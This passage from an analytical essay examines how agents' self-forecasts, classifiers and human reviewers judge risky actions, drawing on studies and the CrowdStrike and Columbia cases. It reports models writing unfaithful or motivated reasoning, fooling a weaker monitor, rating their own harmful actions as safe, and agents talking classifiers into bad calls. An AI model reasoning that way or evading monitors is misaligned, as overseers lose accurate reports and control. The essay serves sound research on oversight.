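Planning the final test before choosing a policy also helps. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2025) describes a method that weighs a policy's expected benefit against its chance of showing a significant improvement in data held back for testing. The policies most likely to pass stay close to existing practice, because the data contain more evidence about such policies. An agent could likewise prefer an action whose safety someone will be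 able to check.

A developer could combine the remedies in this order:

1. Decide how to test the chosen action, and keep that evidence away from the simulator and the agent. If nobody can test or undo an action, look for a reversible version of it.
2. Simulate the candidates and shrink each score towards the average for its class.
3. Add a margin for the uncertainty that remains, and compare the results with the familiar action and with doing nothing.
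4. Validate the chosen action once. If it fails, stop or ask a person, and don't move on to the next candidate.

Shrinkage comes before the margin because a margin on raw scores doesn't correct for selection. In the example, a deletion that scored 1.4% has an adjusted risk of 5.5%, with a remaining standard deviation of about 0.95 points. Adding 1.645 standard deviations gives an upper bound of 7.1%. Unlike the bound on the raw score, this one still holds with 95% probability for the lowest of the ten scores, provided the class is right. Validation comes last because independent evidence is scarce.

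When no independent evidence exists and the action can't be undone, the approval request should show the person deciding the adjusted risk of 5.5% and the reference class behind it. If it shows only the raw 1.4%, that person will rely on the number that selection has distorted most.

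## Consequence reasoning written after the choice is made

An agent built on a reasoning model usually writes out its thoughts before it acts. Before deleting the bucket of old installers, it might write that nobody has read the files in 90 days, that no service depends on them, and that deletion is therefore safe. This is a simulation check in which the agent is its own simulator. In some of the traces from Zhao and colleagues, an agent prepared an action and then asked a forecaster about it. When the agent writes the forecast itself, its preference for the action can shape the prediction.

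### What a foregone conclusion is worth

If an agent would write "safe" regardless of the facts, all actions pass, harmful or harmless. The miss rate is 100% and the likelihood ratio of a pass is 1, so even a detailed forecast is no evidence of safety.

Most agents probably fall somewhere between this extreme and an honest assessment. Suppose a share d of an agent's forecasts are foregone conclusions. The rest are honest assessments that miss 10% of harmful actions and raise false alarms on 5% of harmless ones. Then:

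miss rate = d + (1 − d) × 10%

share of harmless actions that pass = d + (1 − d) × 95%

| Foregone conclusions (d) | Miss rate | Likelihood ratio of a pass | Risk after a pass, from a 20% prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 0.11 | 2.6% |
| 20% | 28% | 0.29 | 6.8% |
| 50% | 55% | 0.56 | 12% |
| 90% | 91% | 0.91 | 19% |
| 100% | 100% | 1 | 20% |

Even if only a fifth of the forecasts are written to support a choice already made, the miss rate nearly triples. A reader usually can't tell from a single forecast which kind it is, because both kinds can cite the same access log in the same confident tone.

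### Early commitment, omitted causes and biased reasoning

An agent may settle on the deletion before it writes anything. Its forecast might then be accurate and still have no effect on what it does. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) gives three examples from a simulated grid world in which a model correctly reported that a direction was blocked, then moved that way and hit the wall.

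The reasoning can also leave out the real cause of the choice. The agent might choose this bucket because it came first in a list, but mention only the access log. Researchers call such reasoning unfaithful.

The agent may also start with a preference for deleting and then reason towards it. It considers harm to outside users but dismisses it too easily. Psychologists call this motivated reasoning. Such reasoning can still change the decision, because the agent might not be able to explain away a log entry showing a download yesterday. A pass from such an agent is therefore weak evidence of safety, but it helps rule out the most obvious harms.

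In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, Howe and Carroll (2025) stress that motivated reasoning and unfaithfulness are separate problems. A model can record its reasoning perfectly and still mislead a reviewer if that reasoning was biased towards a conclusion.

### Tool calls that researchers could predict before the reasoning

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied a simple action in two reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, which could either call a tool, such as a weather service, or not. Just before each model began to reason, they recorded its activations, the numbers the network computes internally as it processes text. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier, to predict from these activations whether the model would call a tool.

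The probe's AUROC (0.5 for guessing, 1 for perfect separation) was above 0.9 for both models on both benchmarks, and above 0.95 in three of the four cases. The probe's prediction before the reasoning matched its prediction at the end more than 80% of the time.

To test whether these activations affect the decision, the researchers took the average difference between activations that preceded a call and those that didn't, then added or subtracted it as the model worked. At the strongest settings, this flipped between 11% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model, the benchmark and the direction of the change. An equivalent change derived from an unrelated true-or-false task flipped none.

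In one example, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark", but the only tool available set the volume. Qwen3-4B normally replied that it couldn't play songs. When its activations were altered, it reasoned its way to setting the volume to 100. Two language models judged how the written reasoning had changed. On one benchmark, they gave the same verdict on 58 cases in which the alteration made Qwen call a tool. In 53 of these, the verdict was that Qwen had invented facts, settings or user wishes to support the call.

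This is good evidence that a model can produce reasons for a choice that something else caused. It is weaker evidence that models normally commit early, because the researchers altered the activations throughout the reasoning, not just before it. Altering them also left many decisions unchanged. It is often obvious from a request whether any of the tools fits, so a model could reasonably decide at once. Early commitment is more worrying when recognizing the danger takes some thought.

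Two other studies found early signs of the decision. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) reports that probes could predict tool calls at most layers and positions in nearly every model tested. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) shows that changing one verb in a request, so that it asked for analysis instead of execution, switched Qwen3-8B from a tool call to ordinary text. The researchers traced the choice to a single direction in the activations at the end of the prompt. In that experiment the tool call was the model's first output, so no written reasoning could have affected it.

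### Answers that keep their conclusion and change their reasons

The experiments on omitted causes mostly concern answers to questions rather than actions. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) gave 15 leading models 4,834 pairs of opposite questions, where the right answer is yes to one and no to the other. Each model answered every question ten times, reasoning step by step.

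For example, when researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River in India lies south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, it compared hemispheres and correctly answered no in 198 of 200 attempts. When they asked whether the salt flat lies south of the river, it still answered no in 126 of 200, this time arguing that "south of" means little for places on different continents. It never mentioned the order of the names in its reasoning, although only the order had changed.

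Arcuschin and colleagues classed a pair of questions as unfaithful if the model's accuracy on the two differed by at least 50 percentage points and its errors matched its general lean towards yes or no on such questions. The share of unfaithful pairs ranged from 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a small reasoning budget to 13.49% for GPT-4o-mini.

The lowest rates are hard to interpret because the researchers estimate that about 2% of the pairs are still ambiguous. They also acknowledge that rewording a question may lead a model to recall different facts and base its answer on them. But in a median of 18% of the unfaithful pairs, the model used the same facts and changed its argument, which a difference in recall can't explain.

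None of these rates estimates d. The criteria count only strong and systematic contradictions, and a question about whether one river is further south than another gives a model little reason to favor either answer. An agent with a task to finish may be much more biased toward one answer.

Omissions show up more often in tests with planted hints. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites an earlier finding that reasoning models mentioned their reliance on a hint less than 20% of the time. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes a case in which a misleading hint changed the answer but left the written reasoning nearly the same. If an agent is cutting a cloud bill, a note that the finance team wants the savings today could influence its choice in the same way, and a reviewer might find no mention of the note in the agent's forecast.

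### Reasoning that serves a trained preference

Howe and Carroll used reinforcement learning to give Llama 3 8B Instruct a preference. In one setting, they rewarded it for complying with harmful requests. In the other four, they rewarded one side of a choice, such as a small payment now over a larger one later. At test time, the prompt contained a "constitution", a list of principles that called for the opposite of the rewarded behavior. The model gave only answers and recommendations and took no actions.

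As training went on, the models followed the constitution less and increasingly twisted its principles to excuse this. One model was told to seek the greatest long-term benefit but chose the immediate payoff, reasoning that "I may not even need it in a year". A Gemini model scored how motivated the reasoning was on a five-point scale. One of the researchers scored 50 of the examples by hand, and 46 of those scores were within a point of Gemini's.

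Howe and Carroll then had an untrained copy of Llama 3 8B judge whether each response followed the constitution, once from the answer alone and once from the answer and reasoning together. In all five settings, further training increased the number of violations that this monitor caught from the answer alone but approved when the reasoning was included. A stronger monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, made this mistake on at most two of 60 responses.

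The paper counts only the cases in which reasoning misled the monitor, not any in which it helped, so it doesn't show that the small monitor did worse overall with the reasoning than without it. Each experiment also ran only once. No developer would knowingly train a model entirely on unwanted behaviour, but rewarding an agent for completed tasks might teach it a milder preference for going ahead, which could bias its forecasts in the same way.

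### Models that rate their own actions as safer

*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) reports the most relevant experiment for an agent that assesses its own action. Ten models rated the risk or correctness of actions such as code changes and emails. A model rated the same action either in a fresh conversation, where a user presented it, or in the conversation where it already appeared as the model's own output.

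When GPT-5 rated its own code changes in a fresh conversation, its ratings separated those that passed the tests from those that failed with an AUROC of 0.99. The AUROC fell to 0.89 when it wrote and rated a change in the same response, and to 0.92 when it gave the rating in a later turn of the same conversation. The drop came mainly from higher ratings for incorrect code.

The researchers also collected insecure code that models had written after following planted instructions. In one setting, models were five times as likely to mistakenly approve this code when they reviewed it as their own earlier output. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of disclosing confidential documents at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh conversation, but at 0 after it had disclosed them itself.

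More reasoning did not consistently reduce the bias. Telling a model in a fresh conversation that it had written the code also made little difference, so the bias seems to depend on where the action appears in the conversation. Claude Sonnet 4 judged GPT-5's code with an AUROC of 0.99 even when the conversation presented the code as Claude's own. A developer who tests an agent's self-assessment on another model's actions may therefore measure a much lower miss rate than the agent will have in use.

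The study used short, simple tasks and models that are now outdated. Still, it supports asking for the risk assessment in a new conversation, which is an easy precaution.

### When the reasoning does change the outcome

Written reasoning can change what a model does. In *Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026), Qwen3-8B followed synthetic group conversations and decided when to speak. Without reasoning, it interrupted at 98.9% of the moments when it should have stayed silent. With reasoning, this fell to 23.2%, but the share of useful openings it missed rose from 2.6% to 57.9%.

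A probe could barely predict these decisions before the reasoning began. Its AUROC was 0.664, compared with 0.631 for a classifier that saw only the text of the conversation. The probe's AUROC was 0.976 after the reasoning. Mendi and Bent warn that a probe applied this late may only detect the conclusion the model has just written, so they also altered the reasoning.

Cutting the reasoning short changed many decisions, but much of this effect came from disrupting the format, since replacing the reasoning with neutral filler of the same length changed even more. The content had a smaller effect of its own. Keeping the first half of the real reasoning moved decisions back towards those the model made with all of it, by a modest but statistically reliable amount.

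Ke, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools*, found similar evidence for tool calls. When the models wrote no reasoning, detectors could identify unnecessary and missing calls from activations at the end of the prompt. When the models reasoned first, the most informative activations were at the end of the reasoning. Reasoning also led models to make fewer unnecessary calls but miss more necessary ones.

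The difficulty of the question may explain much of the disagreement between these studies. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tested five small models on four kinds of yes-or-no question. Probes predicted the final answer before the model began reasoning, with an AUROC above 0.9 on most tasks but only 0.69 to 0.88 on logical deduction. Reasoning also helped most on logical deduction, where it raised Gemma 2 9B's accuracy from 65% to 90%.

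Their study also shows that a predictable answer can still change when the reasoning changes. The models could mostly answer questions about anachronisms without any reasoning, but when the researchers replaced a model's correct reasoning with a version containing a mistake, more than half of these answers changed in every model.

An agent's forecast is therefore most likely to affect its decision when the agent finds the question hard. But a dangerous action can look like an easy choice. For example, deleting a bucket that nobody inside the company has read for 90 days seems simple, so the agent may decide too early, without thinking enough about users outside the company.

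### Testing whether the forecast could have come out differently

One test is to have the agent forecast consequences before it proposes an action. The agent would describe what happens if it deletes the bucket, moves the files or leaves them alone, then choose. The developer can compare these forecasts with those the agent writes after proposing a deletion. If only the forecasts written before the choice mention the danger to outside users, the ones written afterward are probably justifications.

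Howe and Carroll tested something similar in four choice settings, where the main prompt asked the model for its preferred answer before it worked through the constitution. When they removed that request, the models complied more on average, but in most settings compliance still fell as training went on. Changing the order can't remove a preference that training has already created. The task may also reveal the desired answer. If an agent has to cut costs, it is clear from the start that deletion would help.

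Another test reverses the proposal. The developer gives the agent the same records twice, and has it propose deleting the bucket in one run and keeping it in the other. In both runs, the agent must answer the same question, whether deletion would harm anyone. (Asking only whether its own proposal is safe would not work, because deleting and keeping could both be safe.) The test should include some buckets whose records show an outside user and some whose records show none. The results might look like these invented figures:

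| Agent's proposal | Calls deletion safe when there is an outside user | Calls deletion safe when there is none | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the bucket | 90% | 95% | 0.95 |
| Keep the bucket | 20% | 85% | 0.24 |

This agent can recognise the danger, but mostly stops once it has proposed the deletion. Its forecast would be useful evidence if the developer collected it before the proposal, but nearly worthless afterwards.

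Consistent verdicts can still be wrong, for example if the records don't mention the outside users. Arcuschin and colleagues similarly treat consistency as necessary but not sufficient for faithful reasoning.

The developer can also change a fact that the forecast relies on. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) uses this kind of experiment to evaluate explanations of models' behaviour, and reports cases in which the written reasoning left out important parts of the decision. If an agent writes that deletion is safe because nobody has read the files for 90 days, the developer can add a download from yesterday to a copy of the log. If the verdict doesn't change, it didn't depend on the lack of recent reads.

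Finally, a separate model can argue that the action will cause harm. It should receive the command and the records but not the agent's justification, which might persuade it. A model that always predicts harm is as uninformative as an agent that always predicts safety, so the developer should count only objections that someone can check. For example, the agent can investigate "this address downloaded an installer in March", but "another company might use this bucket" applies to almost any bucket. The second model may also miss the same risks as the agent, especially if both run on the same underlying model.

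### Why auto mode's classifier doesn't see the agent's reasoning

Anthropic removes the agent's own messages from what the auto mode classifier reads, so that the agent "can't talk the classifier into making a bad call". In Anthropic's examples, an agent might claim that the user implicitly approved an action earlier or that the agent definitely owns the target. The company wants the classifier to judge what the agent does and ignore how the agent describes it.

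Anthropic also tried adding the agent's messages and the results of its commands, which made the classifier worse on the real overeager actions. The company suggests that a shorter record is easier to read and less open to influence from the agent's framing. This is plausible, but the comparison added both kinds of text at once, so it doesn't show how much the agent's messages hurt performance by themselves. Showing the classifier only the agent's commands gave the lowest miss rate, but it blocked things the user had plainly requested, so Anthropic kept the user's messages.

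The choice fits the evidence from Howe and Carroll's small monitor, but it hides from the classifier any doubts or bad intentions the agent has written down, as well as the origin of a job's identifier, which the first section discussed. Suppose an agent writes "I assume this volume belongs to the test environment" and then deletes it. A reader of that sentence would know nobody had verified the assumption, but the classifier sees only the command. Anthropic acknowledges that a monitor reading the agent's reasoning could catch a harmless-looking action with a harmful purpose, and regards the two methods as complementary.

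When one agent delegates work to a second, its instructions take the place of the user's messages in the second agent's session, so the work looks fully authorised. Anthropic therefore has the classifier review the task when it is delegated, while the instruction is still identifiable as coming from an agent.

A developer could recover some of the lost information by using the agent's reasoning only as evidence against an action. A separate monitor would read it for guesses, unverified assumptions and signs of harmful intent. The monitor could block the action or send it to a person, but it could not overturn the classifier's block. This follows the advice of Arcuschin and colleagues, who consider written reasoning more useful for discounting a model's output than for certifying it. If the agent offers a fact in favour of the action, such as an empty access log, the checking system should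 retrieve the log directly.

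## CrowdStrike and Columbia: decisions that rested on a check

People can misread a check as easily as agents can, and official investigations have reconstructed two such decisions. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released an update that had passed its validator but crashed millions of computers. In January 2003, engineers at NASA and its contractors used a model to assess whether a piece of foam had damaged the space shuttle Columbia. The model predicted serious damage, but the engineers concluded that it was an overestimate. The shuttle broke up on its way home, killing all seven crew members.

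Neither case involved an AI agent. CrowdStrike's validator compared a file with a written definition and didn't predict what the file would do, so it wasn't a simulation.

### What CrowdStrike's validator compared

CrowdStrike's Falcon sensor runs on customers' computers and looks for signs of an attack. Part of it is a driver in the kernel, the core of Windows, where reading an invalid memory address can crash the machine. Attackers change their methods quickly, so the company sends new detection rules to the sensor between software releases. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that these rules arrive in numbered channel files, which contain configuration data and no program code. The sensor's Content Interpreter compares the rules with activity on the computer.

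In February 2024, a new version of the sensor added a type of rule for detecting attacks that misuse named pipes, which Windows programs use to exchange data. Channel File 291 delivers these rules. Each rule has 21 fields, each holding a pattern to match against one value from the sensor. The definitions file for the new type listed all 21 fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values.

Before release, the Content Validator checked each new channel file against the definitions file, which specified that the sensor would supply 21 values. On 19 July, CrowdStrike released two new rules, one of which had a specific pattern in the 21st field. The validator had passed both because they fitted the definition. When Windows next notified the sensor of relevant activity, the interpreter looked for the 21st value in a list of 20. It read whatever was in memory after the end of the list, treated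 it as an address, and crashed the computer.

CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024) describes the mismatch as a sensor that expected 20 fields and an update that provided 21. The company's lasting repair was to make the sensor supply 21 values, so the update had been correct by its own specification. The validator correctly found that the file matched the definition, but it didn't check the sensor, where the fault was.

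### Why the earlier tests and releases missed the fault

A field can also hold a wildcard, which matches anything. If the 21st field holds a wildcard, the interpreter doesn't need to read the 21st value, so it doesn't matter that the value is missing.

The automated tests of the new rule type used a fixed set of 12 cases. CrowdStrike reports that staff selected the data by hand and put a wildcard in the 21st field of every rule. The company also ran a stress test to see how the new type affected different computers, using a rule meant to match any possible value. That is a reasonable way to test performance, but it also failed to reveal the missing value.

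The first rules for customers also had wildcards in the 21st field. The consultancy Kepner-Tregoe, repeating CrowdStrike's summary, says the first release was on 5 March 2024 and three more followed between 8 and 24 April. These releases worked as expected.

Microsoft's certification programme also tested each new version of the sensor. These tests used the channel files that existed at the time, so they couldn't cover a file written months later.

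None of this testing provided evidence about the missing value. Every test and release would have gone just as well whether the sensor supplied 20 values or 21, so for this fault the likelihood ratio of a pass was 1. The rule of three leads to the same conclusion. None of the 12 test cases or four releases used the 21st field, so they set no upper bound on the rate of this failure. Counting them as 16 independent successes would wrongly give an upper bound of 3/16, or about 19%.

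### How the passes became grounds for release

Before the outage, CrowdStrike tested the first rule of each type and in effect relied on that test for later ones. It could release a later rule without testing it because the validator had passed it and earlier rules of the same type had worked. The company now tests every new rule before release.

The file did match its definition, and earlier rules had run safely on customers' machines, but nobody had run the new rule on a sensor. The crash came with the next notification from Windows, so testing the rule on a single computer would probably have revealed it.

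CrowdStrike had some reason to trust its validator, but not enough for an update that could crash millions of machines at once. Rapid updates protect customers from new attacks, and every extra test delays that protection. After the outage, the company checked its other rule types on every platform and found none with the wrong number of inputs, so the validator's assumption had been correct for every type except one.

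### The outage and the repairs

The usual count of affected computers comes from Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024). The company put the number at 8.5 million, less than 1% of all Windows devices, according to Doan and Day's *The worst IT catastrophe ever hit less than 1% of all Microsoft* (2024). Affected machines got stuck in a loop of crashing and restarting. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* reports major disruption at organisations including hospitals and airlines.

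CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) compared the number of sensors online with the number a week earlier. More than 97% were back by 24 July and about 99% by 29 July, when the remaining difference was within normal weekly variation.

The root cause analysis lists changes at several points in the process:

| Change | What it does |
|---|---|
| Count the inputs when building the sensor | Reveals a disagreement between the code and the definition before release |
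| Check the length of the list in the interpreter | Stops the interpreter from reading past the end of the list |
| Test a specific pattern in every field | Makes the tests use every value |
| Add checks to the validator | Rejects rules that need more values than the sensor supplies |
| Test each new rule in the interpreter | Runs the actual rule before customers receive it |
| Release in stages | Limits how many machines a bad rule can reach |

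The first four changes deal with this fault and similar ones. The last two can also help with faults nobody has anticipated. In a staged release, the company sends a rule to a small group of machines first, waits, studies the data from them, and then either sends the rule to a larger group or withdraws it. If the first group had contained 1% of the machines that crashed, the update would have stopped 85,000 computers instead of 8.5 million. Customers can now also choose when and where to install these updates.

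Staged release works well for catching crashes because they are immediate and easy to notice. An agent could likewise change a setting on one server before changing it on a thousand. Staging is less useful if the harm is delayed or happens to someone else, as with the installer bucket.

### Crater's calibration and the foam

CrowdStrike's validator gave no warning. At NASA, the model did give one, and the engineers had to decide whether to believe it.

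The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) describes how a piece of insulating foam broke off the shuttle's external fuel tank 81.7 seconds after launch and hit the left wing. Engineers saw the strike the next day on film of the launch, but no camera showed exactly where the foam had hit or what damage it had done. It might have hit the heat-resistant tiles on the underside of the wing or the panels along its leading edge, which were made of a carbon composite called reinforced carbon-carbon (RCC).

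Engineers at Boeing, a NASA contractor, estimated the damage to the tiles with a model called Crater. Its equation began in 1966 as a way to predict damage from tiny meteoroids, and engineers adapted it for the shuttle's tiles between 1979 and 1985:

p = 0.0195 × (L/d)^0.45 × d × ρ^0.27 × (V − V₀)^(2/3) / (S^(1/4) × T^(1/6))

Here p is the depth of penetration. L, d and ρ are the length, diameter and density of the foam, V is the part of the foam's velocity at right angles to the surface, and V₀ is the velocity needed to break the tile's coating. S is the tile's compressive strength and T is its density.

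Engineers had fitted the equation to tests with small projectiles, and it was normally used to assess pieces of ice that might fall on the shuttle during launch. The foam that hit Columbia was far larger, though some of its other properties were within the model's range:

| Property | Tested or validated range | Foam in the Columbia analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | Up to 3 cubic inches | 1,200 cubic inches |
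| Diameter | 0.4 to 2.0 inches | 6 inches |
| Length divided by diameter | 1 to 20 | 3.3 |
| Density | 1 to 3 pounds per cubic foot | 2.4 pounds per cubic foot |
| Velocity | Up to 810 feet per second | About 700 feet per second |

The Board's best estimate was that the foam had 400 times the volume of the largest test projectile. The engineers' highest estimate at the time was 1,920 cubic inches, or 640 times the projectile's volume. Nobody had tested larger pieces because nobody believed such debris could hit the shuttle. The tests had also used single tiles, whereas the shuttle's tiles were installed in groups.

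The equation still gives an answer for a large piece of foam. At the same speed and with the same materials, it predicts a hole about 11 times as deep for a cylinder 20 inches long and 6 inches wide as for a test cylinder 3 inches long and 3/8 of an inch wide. Only tests with larger pieces could have shown whether a real hole would be 11 times as deep, or 5 or 30 times.

More general computer models could handle a wider range of projectiles, but Boeing and NASA had not approved them, because matching their results to test data would take time. Crater was quick, but the engineer who ran it, though certified, had used it only twice before and had reservations about using it for this piece of foam. Responsibility for the model had just moved from a Boeing office in California to one in Houston, and the engineer did not consult the more experienced analysts in California.

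### Why the engineers discounted the prediction

Crater predicted damage deeper than the thickness of the tile. If the prediction was correct, the heat of re-entry could reach the shuttle's aluminium structure and burn through it. The engineers had two reasons to think the real damage would be less severe.

In the calibration tests, Crater had predicted deeper holes than the projectiles made, so engineers called it conservative. The equation also ignored the dense lower layer of each tile, which is much stronger than the material above it. The engineers concluded that the foam would not have gone through this layer.

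The argument about the dense layer was sensible, since a model that leaves out a strong layer may well overstate the damage. But without tests on large pieces of foam, the engineers couldn't know whether the layer was strong enough. The argument from past results was weaker, because the engineers used an error measured on projectiles of up to 3 cubic inches to correct a prediction for a piece hundreds of times larger. This is the same mistake as shrinking a risk score towards the average for the wrong class of actions. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board notes that Crater is conservative within its validated limits, and that its precision outside them is unknown.

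The team noted on one of its own slides that soft foam needs a lot of energy to break a tile's hard coating, but that once the coating breaks, small increases in energy can cause much more damage. The damage from a small piece that barely breaks the coating may therefore be a poor guide to the damage from a large piece that breaks it easily.

The analysis of the wing's leading edge mattered more, because investigators found that the foam had struck there. The engineers used a similar equation that an earlier team had calibrated in 1984 with pieces of ice. It predicted that debris would penetrate the RCC at impact angles above 15 degrees. A separate study of possible foam paths included one that hit the RCC at 21 degrees. Foam is less dense than ice, so the engineers judged that it would not penetrate at angles up to 21 degrees, which was just enough to clear the one case the equation had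 flagged. Some of them were uncomfortable with the extrapolation, but nobody did another analysis of the RCC.

Foam should do less damage than ice of the same size and speed. But the ice in the 1984 tests was less than an inch wide and under 4 inches long. The foam's lower density reduced the expected damage while its greater size increased it, and the team had no tests of material that was both that light and that large.

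Crater's prediction did not prove that the shuttle would burn through, because a model used so far outside its tested range can be wrong in either direction. The tile result also concerned a part of the wing that may not have caused the accident. The engineers should have treated the damage as unknown and looked for other evidence. Instead, they discounted two warnings and concluded that there was no danger. Their role resembled that of the second stage of Anthropic's classifier, which can allow an action that the first stage has flagged. Such a decision is only as good as the reasoning behind it, and the engineers relied on tests that didn't fit the case.

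Investigators study cases that ended badly, so Columbia can't show how often engineers are right to overrule a model. For small pieces of ice, discounting Crater's predictions may often have been reasonable. A broader criticism in Spaceflight Now's list of the Board's findings is that NASA's tools, including Crater, were inadequate for judging debris damage before launch, after launch or in orbit.

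### How the caveats disappeared on the way to managers

On the morning of 24 January, the engineers presented their analysis to the Mission Evaluation Room, which provided engineering support during the flight. They stressed that they didn't know where the foam had hit and that they were using Crater far outside its database. The briefing ended with the conclusion that the analysis did not show a threat to the shuttle's safety.

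The slides gave the doubts less prominence. One was titled "Review Of Test Data Indicates Conservatism for Tile Penetration", and only its last lines mentioned that the foam had a volume of 1,920 cubic inches, compared with 3 in the test. Edward Tufte, an expert on presenting information, analysed the slide for the Board and suggested that a better title would have called the two models irrelevant. In an assurance argument, the size difference would count as a defeater, a specific reason the evidence might not support the claim.

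An hour later, Don McCormack, who managed the evaluation room, summarised the findings for the Mission Management Team, which was in charge of the flight. He had about three minutes and didn't show the slides. He reported that there could be significant tile damage but that the thermal analysis did not indicate a burn-through. He also mentioned "a lot of uncertainty" about how big the foam was, where it had hit, and at what angle.

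McCormack told managers that the numbers that went into Crater were uncertain, but he left out the model's own limits. He described Crater as the official tool for estimating damage, and nobody in the transcript mentions that the foam was hundreds of times larger than the test pieces. A manager who heard only that the inputs were uncertain could assume that the engineers had tried a range of sizes and angles and found no danger in any of them. To doubt the answer, the manager needed to know that the model was unreliable for every size they had tried.

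Linda Ham, who chaired the meeting, asked whether the absence of a burn-through meant no catastrophic damage and only some tiles to replace. McCormack agreed. Nobody asked a technical question about the analysis.

| Record | Conclusion about damage | Doubts included |
|---|---|---|
| Crater's result, 18–19 January | Hole deeper than the tile | The analyst had reservations |
| Engineers' briefing, 24 January, 7:00 | No safety problem shown | Location of the strike, and foam far outside the test data |
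| Management meeting, 8:00 | Significant tile damage possible, but no burn-through | Size, location and angle |
| Evaluation room's log, 8:59 | No apparent safety problem, but tiles may need repair | None |
| Official minutes of the meeting | Debris strike not mentioned | None |

A shortened report can still include the most important caveat. "The model has never been tested on anything this large" takes a few seconds to say, and it is more useful to a manager than a general statement that the analysis is uncertain, because it suggests what to ask next.

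The managers' expectations also mattered. Foam had hit shuttles on earlier flights without causing a disaster, and many managers regarded it as a maintenance problem. The night before the briefing, a flight director wrote to the crew that there was "absolutely no concern for entry". Better slides might not have changed the minds of people who had reached a conclusion before hearing the analysis.

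### The photographs that nobody took

The engineers asked for pictures of the wing in orbit, which could have shown the damage, or at least narrowed down where the foam had hit, without relying on Crater. NASA staff and contractors made three separate requests, and the Defense Department began to prepare. NASA cancelled the work about 90 minutes after asking for it, because managers could not identify anyone with a formal "requirement" for pictures.

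The engineers understood that to show a "mandatory" need for the pictures, they had to demonstrate that the damage was dangerous, which they couldn't do without the pictures. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that NASA had reversed the burden of proof. Engineers had to prove that the shuttle was unsafe, when managers should have required proof that it was safe. An agent's operator makes the same mistake by requiring reviewers to prove that an action is harmful before letting them examine the facts that the check left out.

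Some managers also believed that nothing could be done about serious damage. After the accident, the Board asked NASA to test this belief. NASA found that astronauts could easily have inspected the wing on a spacewalk. It rated a repair in orbit as high-risk and a rescue by another shuttle, Atlantis, as challenging but feasible. Working around the clock, ground crews could have had Atlantis ready by 10 February, five days before Columbia's crew would have run out of the means to remove carbon dioxide from the air.

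The rescue plan depended on managers knowing about the damage before the seventh day of the flight, 22 January. They had asked for the engineers' results by 24 January. Even a perfect analysis delivered that day would have been too late for the plan as NASA studied it, so the inspection would have had to start while the model's answer was still uncertain.

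## What human reviewers and assurance arguments can take from a pass

NASA's managers judged the damage to Columbia from a three-minute summary, and a developer who supervises a coding agent may give each command only a few seconds. In August 2026, Anthropic published a study of how many dangerous commands these supervisors catch. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work with a coding agent in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command, which did not run in either case.

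The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while auto mode's classifier blocked 937 (89%). The testers blocked about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Fatigue could explain the difference, but Anthropic doesn't report whether it chose the position of the planted prompt at random. If it didn't, the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

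### The commands that both people and the classifier missed

Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and that testers blocked 6 that the classifier allowed. Together with the totals, these two numbers give the whole table:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
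| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If people review only the commands that the classifier allows, their review can affect only the 116 commands in the middle column. The testers blocked 6 of these (5%), compared with 137 of the 937 commands (15%) that the classifier would have stopped anyway. Human review was therefore less effective on the commands where it was needed most. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance, because the 95% interval for 6 in 116 is about 2% to 11%, which is below 15%. The testers and the classifier may have relied on similar signs of danger, so both missed commands without those signs.

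This overlap explains only part of the problem. The main cause is that the testers approved almost everything, so they would have blocked only about 16 of the 116 even if they and the classifier had missed commands independently. With the actual overlap, adding a tester after the classifier would have reduced the share of dangerous commands that got through from 11.0% to 10.4%.

The testers never saw the classifier's verdicts, so the study can't show whether people defer to one. It is also the vendor's own study, published to support making auto mode the default. Losing a database in the test environment would not have affected the testers, and people may look harder at commands that affect their own work.

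Real users do review some things carefully. According to Anthropic, they reject 39% of the plans its agent presents for approval but only 3% of individual permission requests. Plans are rare and explain what the agent intends to do, whereas permission prompts are frequent. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference. A long record of approvals for a type of action is therefore poor evidence that anyone has checked it.

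### What a displayed verdict does to scrutiny

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and discount information that contradicts them. The best experiments on this come from medicine and fact-checking, where people had to decide whether to believe an AI's conclusion. None of them tested a "no harm found" message from an agent's simulator.

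The largest effect comes from a study by Dratsch and colleagues, which the review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%. These figures don't show how well the radiologists would have done without suggestions.

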